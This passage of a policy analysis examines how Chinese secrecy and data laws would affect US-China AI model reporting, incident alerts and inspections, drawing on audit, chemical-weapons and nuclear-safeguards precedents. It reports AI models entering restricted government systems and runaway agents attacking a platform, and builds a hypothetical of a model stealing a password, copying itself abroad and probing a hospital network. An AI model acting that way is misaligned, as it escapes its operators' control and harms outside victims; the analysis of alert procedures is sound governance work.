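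Under an agreement, the Chinese government could solve the travel problem more easily than the whistleblower problem, since it can approve trips for anyone it wants to send. The United States could help by granting visiting Chinese experts immunity from arrest, which would address the fear of detention that the Wall Street Journal reported. But the government would have chosen everyone who travelled, and they would know it could refuse their next trip.

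### The State Security Ministry's position on AI

In a September 2026 article in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated in Cowhig 2026). His ministry would probably strongly influence which inspectors China admitted and which employees they could question, so the article is useful evidence of the resistance an agreement would meet.

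*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks. The first was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours and threaten the Communist Party's rule. The others concerned cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and war. On cyberattacks, he cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

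His remarks on espionage are the most relevant to disclosure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him as saying that foreign intelligence agencies use web crawlers and data mining to collect "key national data, trade secrets and citizens' privacy". He also warned that Chinese users were leaking sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products. He called for stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and specific laws on AI research and use. He would probably object to giving foreigners a complete chip register, since he already worries about what they can piece together from scattered data.

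Yet Chen's concern about American cyber models gives China its own reason to want an agreement. His ministry would benefit if the United States had to report the abilities of such models, or warn Beijing when someone stole one. He also wrote in favour of a "fair and open international AI rules system", but he was arguing against technology barriers, and neither Martin nor China Daily reports him taking a position on inspections. The Cyberspace Administration may be more receptive to an agreement about accidents. The day after Chen's article appeared, the administration published a new version of its AI governance framework, which treats loss of control over AI as a core risk.

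## Reporting models and exchanging incident alerts

Chinese law would probably let a short report on an AI model leave the country with few approvals. A detailed report on the same model could need approval from several authorities, and officials would probably never release some of its contents.

The example is a private company in Hangzhou that has trained a closed model in a rented commercial data centre and plans to release it next month. The company submits an eight-field report to China's national authority. The authority sends the report to a treaty body that shares everything with the United States, as in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. No Chinese authority seems to have ruled on a report of this kind, so the answers in the last column are estimates based on the texts of the laws.

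| Field | Main legal obstacle | Who must approve | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None, unless it does secret work | Nobody | Free |
| Training compute | Trade secret rules; State Secrets Law if the run used a military cluster | Developer | Free, as a total for one commercial run |
| Data centre location | Data export rules if the site is critical infrastructure; State Secrets Law if the armed forces use it | Cyberspace Administration; the military for its own sites | City free; exact address may need approval |
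| Chip count | State Secrets Law, on combined data | Secrecy administration | Total needs approval; serial numbers probably refused |
| Training data sources | Trade secret rules; data export rules | Developer; Cyberspace Administration for important data | Summary free; full list may need approval |
| Dangerous-capability test results | State Secrets Law; data export rules | Secrecy administration in doubtful cases; Cyberspace Administration | Grades probably free; details need approval; working attack methods probably refused |
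| Safeguards | Trade secret rules; work secrets | Developer; the regulator for anything it supplied | Outline free; filter lists need approval |
| Military use | State Secrets Law | Military authorities | Probably refused |

The company reports to a Chinese body, so it does not need the approval that the Data Security Law requires for giving data to foreign law enforcement.

### The difficult fields

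The main risk in reporting training compute is that a reader could use it to work out other facts, such as how many chips the company used. If the report gave a total of 10^24 FLOP and showed that training took ten days, an analyst using Scher and colleagues' assumptions could infer that the company had used about 1,200 H100s or equivalent chips. To keep the chip count secret, an official would therefore have to withhold the training dates too. The report could also give compute as a range, such as 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP.

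The exact address of the data centre is sensitive if the state has designated the cloud operator as critical infrastructure, or if the armed forces rent capacity in the same building. The developer may not know whether either is true, so the cloud operator would have to check. Some Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A company that trained its model on American chips in another country would have a commercial reason to leave the location blank, even if Chinese law allowed it to answer.

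The number of chips at one commercial site reveals little, but the combined total for every developer could be a state secret. The national authority might therefore send its early reports without difficulty but need the secrecy administration's opinion before sending later ones. Serial numbers are more sensitive, because they could expose breaches of US export controls.

A paragraph on the main sources of training data should be enough for most purposes, and it would avoid the doubts about trade secrets and important data that a full list raises.

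A table of grades from dangerous-capability tests should be fairly easy to release, but a separate rule restricts some of the details. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations on software vulnerabilities have barred people who find or collect undisclosed flaws from sharing them with foreigners other than the product's maker. If the Hangzhou model found an unknown flaw in an American operating system during testing, the company could tell the system's maker but not the treaty body.

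In the safeguards field, a Chinese developer could safely say that it trained the model to refuse certain requests and that it filters inputs and outputs. However, the national standard for generative AI services also calls for a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, many of them political. Disclosing the full library would show foreigners what the censors prohibit, and officials could treat any terms they had supplied as work secrets. A treaty about dangerous capabilities does not need this material and could exclude political filtering from the field.

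Military use is the field China would be most likely to leave blank. Even a yes-or-no answer would be awkward, because if China answered "no" for most models and declined to answer for a few, readers would know which ones the armed forces used. To avoid revealing this, China would have to decline to answer for every model. The developer of an openly released model may not know whether the armed forces use it, since anyone can download the weights.

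### What Beijing already collects

Chinese regulators already hold some of the information in these fields. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file the type of algorithm and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, extended filing to public-facing services such as chatbots. A company typically submits a security self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and another 955 applications or functions a related registration, according to *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026).

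These filings would help the national authority complete the fields on the developer, training data and safeguards, but would help much less with dangerous capabilities. The national standard requires at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of those sampled. Its 31 risks mostly concern unlawful content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of people's rights, so a model could pass and still be good at designing pathogens. The 2023 measures also do not mention training compute.

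Unreleased models are a bigger gap, because the measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. The Hangzhou company may therefore not have filed anything yet. Unreleased models would be particularly important under an AI agreement, because a developer can still fix a dangerous one before release.

The police also collect information. In 2026, local cyber police inspected registered models and services across the country. Faisal reports that more than 60 per cent of the companies inspected had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data. More than 200 services had not implemented China's multi-level protection scheme, which sets security requirements according to a system's importance. Some models leaked personal information or internal passwords. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau announced these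 results on 6 December but did not say how many companies were inspected, so outsiders cannot tell how representative the results are.

The bureau warned that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove a service secure. It also found that a leading developer, which it did not name, had left the vetting and training of its data labellers entirely to suppliers. If the national authority copied that company's filing into a treaty declaration, it might unintentionally make a false statement. The company might also be unable to describe its data accurately. The bureau has told companies to keep logs that let them trace and explain their training data, and these logs would be just as useful for a model report.

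### Passing the information abroad

Requiring a company to give information to the Chinese government does not make that information legal to send abroad. Article 19 of the 2023 measures requires a company under inspection to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. It also requires the officials and institutions involved to keep any state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential, and bars them from unlawfully giving these to others.

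The Cyberspace Administration could therefore have all the information needed to complete the training data field and still have no clear right to forward it. It would need the company's consent, or a Chinese law or regulation authorising the transfer. If it had listed the filing as a work secret, its officials would also need authority to release it.

The June 2026 trade secret rules, which list data, algorithms and code as possible trade secrets, come from China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation. Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws* explains that the information must also have commercial value, not be publicly known, and be protected by suitable confidentiality measures. China Daily's *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations* (2026) stresses that not all data and algorithms qualify. An unpublished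 recipe for mixing training data probably would, but a company's name or a published compute figure clearly would not.

The developer can agree to disclose its own secrets, but sometimes another company holds the information. The cloud operator knows how long the Hangzhou company used its machines, and reporting that figure without permission could reveal a customer's secret. Cloud contracts would need a clause allowing treaty reporting.

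The developer would also have to protect its secrets after disclosing them. If it sent its data recipe to a treaty body without a promise of confidentiality, a competitor could argue that the recipe had lost its legal protection. The rules encourage companies that work across borders to mask data, give people different levels of access and log what they do. A treaty body could do the same, for example by showing the recipe only to named staff and recording each time they opened it.

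Digital Watch notes that the rules also cover infringements abroad that disrupt competition in China or harm Chinese businesses. That might deter an American laboratory from using a leaked report, but it would give the Hangzhou company little practical remedy against the US government. Companies would therefore have a legitimate reason to leave some fields blank, and inspectors would struggle to tell a real trade secret from an excuse. The agreement could reduce this problem by specifying in advance which fields every developer must complete.

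### What the two governments have agreed

Incident alerts have got further than model reports, because the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for them. The two governments had met earlier to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The dialogue ended with the change of US administration.

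The new channel came out of trade talks. After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said they had agreed on a formal AI dialogue with an emergency hotline. He hoped the two sides could reach a common understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong Economic Journal report. Four days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm the hotline. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the question to "the competent department" without naming it, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

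Both governments confirmed the agreement on 26 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the two governments had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and would create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), lists the same three commitments among eight outcomes of the visit, but uses the term "artificial intelligence" instead of "SI". It adds that the two militaries will soon sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so an incident involving a military AI system might fall under either arrangement.

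Neither text defines an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That threshold would fit poorly with Chinese law, because once officials decided that an event threatened national security, they would find it hard to argue that its details were not state secrets. A threshold based on technical facts, such as a model running on outside servers without its operator's permission, would avoid this problem.

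The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". On 28 September Guo said that China was ready to continue talking to the United States about AI, but also wanted a global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations (Xinhua).

On 10 November Bessent described the American plans more fully in a speech in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes points out that China's public summary mentioned neither subject.

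Exchanging testing practices would be much easier under Chinese law than exchanging results. Chinese experts could explain how they choose test questions and grade answers without naming a model, and China already publishes its national standards. They would need to be more careful with questions that test for weapons knowledge, because some are dangerous in themselves. EconoTimes quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects cooperation to start with limited technical information of this less sensitive kind.

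Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne). This would go further than the understanding that Xi and President Biden reached in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

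Neither account mentions the incident channel or a round of the AI dialogue, although a round was due that month. Neither government seems to have published a procedure for sending alerts. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an alert would travel

Two recent incidents show what the channel might have to handle. In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics, though OpenAI reported no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes). Bessent has blamed OpenAI's management for the other incident, in which runaway agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hong Kong Economic Journal). Both incidents involved an American developer, but a Chinese developer could have a similar accident.

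Suppose the Hangzhou company's model obtains a password during a test, copies itself to rented servers in Singapore and begins to probe the network of a private hospital in Ohio. The company shuts down the original within three hours but cannot tell whether other copies are running.

| Step | Published time limit | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company tells the provincial cyberspace office | Four hours | Doubt about whether an escape counts as an incident |
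| Provincial office tells the Cyberspace Administration | One hour for the two most serious grades | Disagreement about the grade |
| Officials review what China may tell the United States | None for the whole review; up to 20 working days if the secrecy administration must classify the information | Secrecy, and fear of admitting fault |
| Chinese contact point tells its American counterpart | None | No published procedure or staffing |
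| China answers American questions | None | New clearance for each answer |

The first two limits come from national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must tell their sector regulator and the police within one hour. But the rules cover events that harm networks, systems or data and have wider effects on the state, society or the economy. They do not mention a model escaping. If the Hangzhou model had copied itself but damaged nothing, the company could plausibly decide that it had no duty to report, in which case the alert would go no further.

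The company could probably warn the hospital itself, since a private hospital is not a law enforcement body and a brief warning should not contain important data.

The longest delay would probably come at the third step, when the Cyberspace Administration consulted the secrecy administration, the police, the Ministry of State Security and the foreign ministry. The secrecy administration could take up to four weeks to rule, though senior leaders could settle the matter in an afternoon. They might hesitate, because Washington would learn from the alert that an intrusion into an American hospital had come from China.

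Yet silence could be more dangerous. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for alerts one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A scholar at Tsinghua University has made the same point, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The Ohio hospital's security staff would see only an intruder using servers in Singapore. If American investigators traced the intrusion to Hangzhou before Beijing had said anything, they would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

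It is also unclear who in Beijing would send the message. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry led the 2024 talks, with support from the science ministry, the state planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry. This time a vice-premier negotiated the channel alongside trade. The foreign ministry is used to speaking to Washington, but the Cyberspace Administration would receive the company's report. If they shared the work, each would need an officer on duty overnight.

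### A form cleared in advance

Chinese officials could avoid most of the secrecy review by approving a standard form before any incident happened. The first message might contain only:

- the time of the event
- its type, chosen from an agreed list such as "model running outside its operator's control"
- the countries and kinds of system affected
- whether copies may still be running
- network addresses that would help the recipient recognise and block the model
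- a contact who is available at any hour

The secrecy administration could rule once that a form limited to these answers does not contain a state secret, and the Cyberspace Administration could confirm that it does not contain important data. A duty officer would then only need to check that nobody had added anything else. The form would omit the developer's name, the model's abilities and the flaw it had exploited. Officials could review those details over the following days and send what they approved in a second message.

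The network addresses are the hardest item to clear in advance, because they might belong to a government or military network. The form could require a separate check for addresses inside China and let foreign ones, such as those of the servers in Singapore, go out immediately. Incidents at military laboratories would probably need a different procedure, and the armed forces might refuse to use the form.

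Advance clearance would not help if the company failed to report the escape, so Chinese regulators would also have to tell developers explicitly that a model running outside their control is a reportable incident, even if it has done no damage. The two governments could test the whole procedure with an invented case, which would let officials time each step without disclosing anything about a real model. The Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China suggests joint or parallel exercises of this kind.

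## How foreign inspectors have gained access in China

Foreign officials already inspect sites and read company records in China despite its secrecy laws. American audit regulators have examined the files of Chinese accounting firms since 2022. Inspectors from two international bodies visit chemical plants and a few nuclear sites, and monitoring stations in China send data to Vienna to help detect nuclear tests.

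### The dispute over audit papers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit body that the US Congress created in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. It inspects the auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States, including auditors based abroad. Its inspectors read *work papers*, the records of what an auditor checked and how it reached its opinion. These can include contracts, bank records and notes of conversations with managers.

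For more than a decade, China refused to give the PCAOB full access. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) calls China an outlier, since most countries had reached agreements with US regulators. Under rules the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued in 2009, Chinese authorities had to carry out most on-site inspections, and foreign regulators had to rely on the results. China's stated concern was that audit work papers could reveal state secrets. A state oil company's papers, for example, might describe undeveloped reserves or its dealings with ministries.

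Chinese auditors faced conflicting legal demands from the United States and China. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for refusing to hand over audit papers. The firms argued that Chinese secrecy law prevented them from complying, and four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each.

The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, could not finish a trial inspection of one mainland audit firm in 2016. Chinese authorities withheld some work papers and redacted others because the papers might contain sensitive information or state secrets, according to Winston & Strawn's *Updates on audit oversight cooperation between US PCAOB and Chinese authorities*. China's securities regulator, the CSRC, described the cooperation in this period as successful. It said it helped the PCAOB review the firm's quality controls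 and the work papers of three companies in 2016 and 2017, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s securities regulator signals willingness to work with US over audit inspections*. Both accounts could be true if the PCAOB saw much, but not all, of what it asked for.

Article 177 of the Securities Law, which took effect in March 2020, bars foreign regulators from conducting investigations directly in China. But it also allows the CSRC to set up cooperation with those regulators, and the later agreement relied on this provision.

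### The threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on the Nasdaq exchange, disclosed that staff had invented much of its revenue. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, the PCAOB decides each year whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting auditors. If so, the SEC identifies the companies that use those auditors. A company identified three years in a row could no longer have its shares traded in the United States.

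The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It affected 15 accounting firms, which had signed audit reports for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion, according to the PCAOB. Trading bans could have begun in 2024.

Chinese regulators began making concessions months before they signed an agreement. In early April 2022 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) published draft rules that dropped the requirement for Chinese authorities to lead on-site inspections. The same month, it began passing documents to the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for three US investigations opened in March. On 12 August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and the insurer China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. On 26 August the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a protocol with the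 PCAOB.

Beijing may have agreed to inspections partly because some of the companies with the most sensitive papers were leaving US stock exchanges. However, the PCAOB could still inspect past audits of companies that had left, and it later chose audits of the kinds that China had previously withheld.

### What the protocol allows

The protocol is unpublished, so outsiders have to rely on what each side has disclosed. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), published on the day of signing, sets out three conditions for complete access. The PCAOB must choose the firms, audits and suspected violations without consulting Chinese officials. Its staff must see complete work papers and be able to keep what they need. Staff must also be able to question everyone involved in an audit.

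The Chinese account emphasizes the role of Chinese officials more than the American account does. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) gave its account in a December 2022 interview, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question* (2022), and in earlier answers. The law firm Davis Polk compares those earlier answers with the American ones in *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*.

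| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | The PCAOB alone decides | The two sides plan inspections after "thorough communication and coordination" |
| Documents | Nobody may withhold or redact anything, for any reason | The Americans get documents through the Chinese regulator |
| Restricted data, such as personal details | Inspectors may view them | The Chinese side gives them "proper treatment" |
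| Interviews | Investigators question witnesses directly and make their own transcripts | Chinese officials take part and assist |

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A regulator can freely choose which audits to inspect and still need to discuss when and where to inspect them. A Chinese official can sit in on an interview without answering for the witness. "Proper treatment" probably refers to the view-only procedure that Davis Polk describes, in which inspectors read restricted data but do not take a copy. If so, the Americans gained the right to see everything in the files, and the Chinese side kept some control over what inspectors could take away.

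Neither account explains how state secrets were handled. Davis Polk expected the audited company to help decide whether the information it gave its auditor contained state secrets. If a company withholds a secret document from its auditor, or removes the secret passages before handing it over, the auditor's file can be complete and unredacted without containing the secret.

### The inspections in Hong Kong

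A second *FACT SHEET* (2022), issued by the PCAOB on 15 December, describes how the board tested the agreement. The board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and reviewed eight audits. They first chose three audits at one firm and two at the other. They later added two audits, one at each firm, in which the firm had supported another auditor, and an eighth after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. The selection included audits of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries.

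Inspectors read thousands of pages on site. To test whether they could also take papers away, they asked for one batch of documents halfway through the fieldwork and another at the end, and the Chinese authorities delivered both on time. The PCAOB had given the CSRC a list of witnesses on 22 August, four days before the signing, and it finished taking their testimony on 11 November. The board concluded that Chinese officials had withheld nothing, and on 15 December it voted to withdraw its 2021 findings.

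Holding the inspections in Hong Kong probably made them easier for Beijing to accept. American officials did not have to work on the mainland, where Article 177 restricts them, and Chinese authorities could check papers before they left the mainland. The PCAOB did not object to the location, because its concern was seeing the papers.

The results suggest that the inspectors saw more than files prepared for show. Seven of the eight audits had unacceptable rates of deficiencies, according to Nicodemus, the editor of the trade publication Compliance Week. In late 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million (PCAOB's *All International Updates*). But eight audits are a small sample of the work of 15 firms, and the deficiencies do not rule out the possibility that someone removed state secrets from the files beforehand.

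### The confidentiality rules of 2023

China completed its own legal changes only after the inspections. On 24 February 2023 the CSRC, the finance ministry, the secrecy administration and the archives administration issued the final version of the rules they had proposed the previous April. The new rules replaced those from 2009 and also cover companies that list through a holding company abroad, as most large Chinese internet companies do. Xinhua's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023) reports that the rules took effect on 31 March, together with new rules on overseas listings.

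A company must now get approval from the competent authority and file with the secrecy administration before it gives documents containing state secrets or the work secrets of state bodies to an auditor, a bank or a foreign regulator. It must tell the auditor in writing how it has handled sensitive material. Work papers produced on the mainland must stay there unless the authorities approve their export. A foreign regulator must make requests through the official cooperation channel, and the company or auditor needs the Chinese regulator's consent before responding.

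These are agency rules, so four departments could change them without going to the legislature. The State Secrets Law and Article 177 did not change. The departments put much of the burden on companies, a common complaint while the rules were in draft. Mike Wong, head of an association of Hong Kong-listed companies, warned of "a fine line between withholding sensitive information and an incomplete disclosure" (South China Morning Post's *China's new audit rules don't answer all US-listed firms' prayers*).

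Hong Kong's own audit regulator waited much longer for mainland audit papers than the PCAOB, which had access to the same kinds of paper within weeks and, unlike the Hong Kong regulator, could trigger mass delistings. Hogan Lovells' *Hong Kong audit regulator reaches landmark agreement over mainland audit papers* reports its chairman as saying that in five inquiries the papers took more than a year to obtain, because several bureaus had to approve the transfer. The Hong Kong regulator reached a new agreement about a year after the PCAOB's inspections.

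### Where audit access stands in 2026

The threat of a trading ban still backs the protocol. In December 2022 Congress cut the period before a ban from three years to two, and the PCAOB can reverse its finding at any time if China obstructs its work.

In a September 2025 speech (PCAOB's *Financial Statement Auditors*), board member George Botic said that the PCAOB was in its fourth year of inspecting firms in China and Hong Kong and had reported serious failings at every firm it had inspected. He also said the market was shifting, with most of the roughly 70 mainland-based companies that had listed in the United States that year using auditors outside China. Those auditors fall under other countries' arrangements with the PCAOB, although much of the evidence about the companies is still in China.

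American officials have since become more doubtful. In February 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would examine whether access was "robust" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). Roland (2026) describes the concern as a suspicion that China may be gaming the agreement (*US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

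The PCAOB has not withdrawn its finding, and inspections continue. In October 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance (China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026)). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he was the first PCAOB head to visit the mainland since the protocol. American inspectors were thus working on the mainland, which they had not needed to do in 2022.

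The audit case is encouraging for an AI agreement, but the comparison is imperfect. Companies write accounts for outsiders to read, and any state secrets in an auditor's files are there by accident. An AI inspectorate would want to see training runs and chips, which may themselves be state secrets. An auditor's file is also adequate if it contains what the auditor relied on, whereas a data centre's records would be misleading if the operator had removed secret jobs, because one of those jobs could be a forbidden training run.

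The United States also has less leverage over AI developers. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in the United States, but DeepSeek is privately owned, and Z.ai and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that leading Chinese technology companies refused to meet a delegation from the commission that advises Congress on China when it visited in July 2026.

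The Americans also gave up little by agreeing to reciprocity. China presented the audit protocol as an agreement between equals, under which each side's regulators could inspect firms in the other country (CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022)). Few American companies list their shares in China, so Chinese inspectors have little reason to use that right. Under an AI agreement, they would have strong reason to ask for access to American data centres, such as those in Texas.

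### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its parties must declare industrial plants that handle chemicals useful for making these weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects those plants. China ratified the Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it came into force, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

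China says in a paper published by the OPCW (2023) that it has the most declared and inspected industrial facilities of any country. It received 467 inspections of all kinds up to the end of 2016, including 107 concerning chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. Between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic interrupted much of the OPCW's work, China received 75 industrial inspections.

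The OPCW carried out 39 inspections in China in 2016, including 28 at industrial plants. Eight of the 28 were at plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals, which are significant precursors with limited commercial use. The other 20 were at plants that handle Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, and at general organic chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows at most 20 inspections a year in one country for those two groups combined, so the OPCW used its full allowance.

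A routine inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention checks a plant's declaration. The American Chemical Society describes it as a cooperative event in which inspectors do not act as investigators. Inspectors give two days' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five for most others. According to India's National Authority for the Convention, they may spend up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 at the others. They compare production records with the declaration, tour the plant and sometimes take samples. The team leader and a representative of the host state's national authority sign the preliminary findings before the inspectors leave, and the host state can comment on the final report.

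China's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention is part of the industry ministry. It compiles the declarations, receives the inspectors and deals with the companies, so a plant manager does not have to decide alone what foreigners may see. The legislature approved ratification in 1996, and China has since issued and revised laws and rules to carry out the Convention (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs).

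Only the head of the OPCW can waive the inspectors' immunity from arrest and search. In return, all staff sign a secrecy agreement that lasts five years after they leave.

#### How managed access works

Under managed access, the host may shield only sensitive items unrelated to the Convention. The Convention sets out this procedure in detail for *challenge inspections*, in which one state accuses another of a violation and asks the OPCW to visit a site.

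The inspectors name the places they want to see, and the host identifies any that are sensitive. The two sides then negotiate how much access the team gets. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, equipment and stores
- log off computers and switch off instruments that show data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether particular chemicals are present
- ask the team to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
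- in exceptional cases, admit only certain inspectors to a room

The host must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the team's concerns about anything it has hidden. If it has covered a machine, for example, it might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may not use these protections to conceal a violation. The inspectors report how much access and cooperation they received, so a state that hides too much can keep its secret but receive an unfavorable report.

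The procedure also gives the host up to 108 hours after the inspection team enters the country to let it into the site. The team can watch the exits in the meantime, which makes it difficult to remove a reactor vessel or tonnes of chemicals unnoticed.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how China would use managed access when accused. China was wary of such inspections during negotiations on the Convention, fearing that others would abuse them to collect intelligence. That fear grew in 1993, when the United States alleged that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none.

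#### Who may read the declarations

The Convention's Confidentiality Annex limits what information inspectors may request and how the OPCW handles it. Inspectors may ask only for what they need to do their job, and states can designate the information they supply as confidential. OPCW staff may read confidential information only if their work requires it. The OPCW grades documents by sensitivity and investigates leaks, and a special commission can settle disputes over leaks. According to India's national authority, the OPCW gives inspection reports its most protected grade.

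Under the annex, the OPCW routinely gives each state's declarations to the other parties, which need them to judge whether that state is complying. China has therefore accepted for nearly three decades that American officials can read its declarations about its chemical industry, under confidentiality rules that also bind the United States.

China had good reasons to accept inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The rules apply to every member, which made them easier to defend at home than a demand from Washington. The Convention has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members since 2000, so staying out would have hurt China's large chemical industry. Joining also gave China a legal right to have Japan destroy, at Japan's expense, the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China.

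The comparison with AI is weakest where the evidence is digital. A chemical plant needs particular pipes and vessels, and a sample can reveal a banned substance without revealing a company's recipe. But the same chips can run a permitted chatbot and a forbidden training run on the same day. An operator could also delete logs or weights within minutes, whereas 108 hours is not long enough to clean every trace of nerve agent from a factory. Most of the plants that inspectors have visited in China also make ordinary commercial products. Their owners may fear industrial espionage, but the state has much less to lose from a visit to a pesticide factory than from one to the computers that train its best AI models.

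### Nuclear safeguards at sites China selects

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses *safeguards* to check that states do not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, so it has no such duty.

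China has let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect some of its civil nuclear facilities. It joined the agency in 1984 and signed a *voluntary offer agreement* in September 1988, which took effect a year later. Under the agreement, China lists civil facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. China can take a facility off the list. The agency has selected only a few, including a power reactor at Qinshan, a small research reactor near Beijing and an enrichment plant in Shaanxi that uses Russian centrifuges.

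At a selected site, the operator reports how much nuclear material it holds, and inspectors check the figures by measuring items, reading records and using seals or cameras. The IAEA must protect any industrial secrets it learns. Its standard safeguards agreement lets inspectors examine especially sensitive design information at the facility, so the state doesn't have to send it to Vienna. The China Atomic Energy Authority deals with the agency, and China has a say in which inspectors it accepts.

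China signed an additional protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1998, and it took effect in March 2002. Such protocols give inspectors wider access in most states, but China's is meant to help the agency find secret nuclear programmes elsewhere. It therefore mainly requires China to report its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons.

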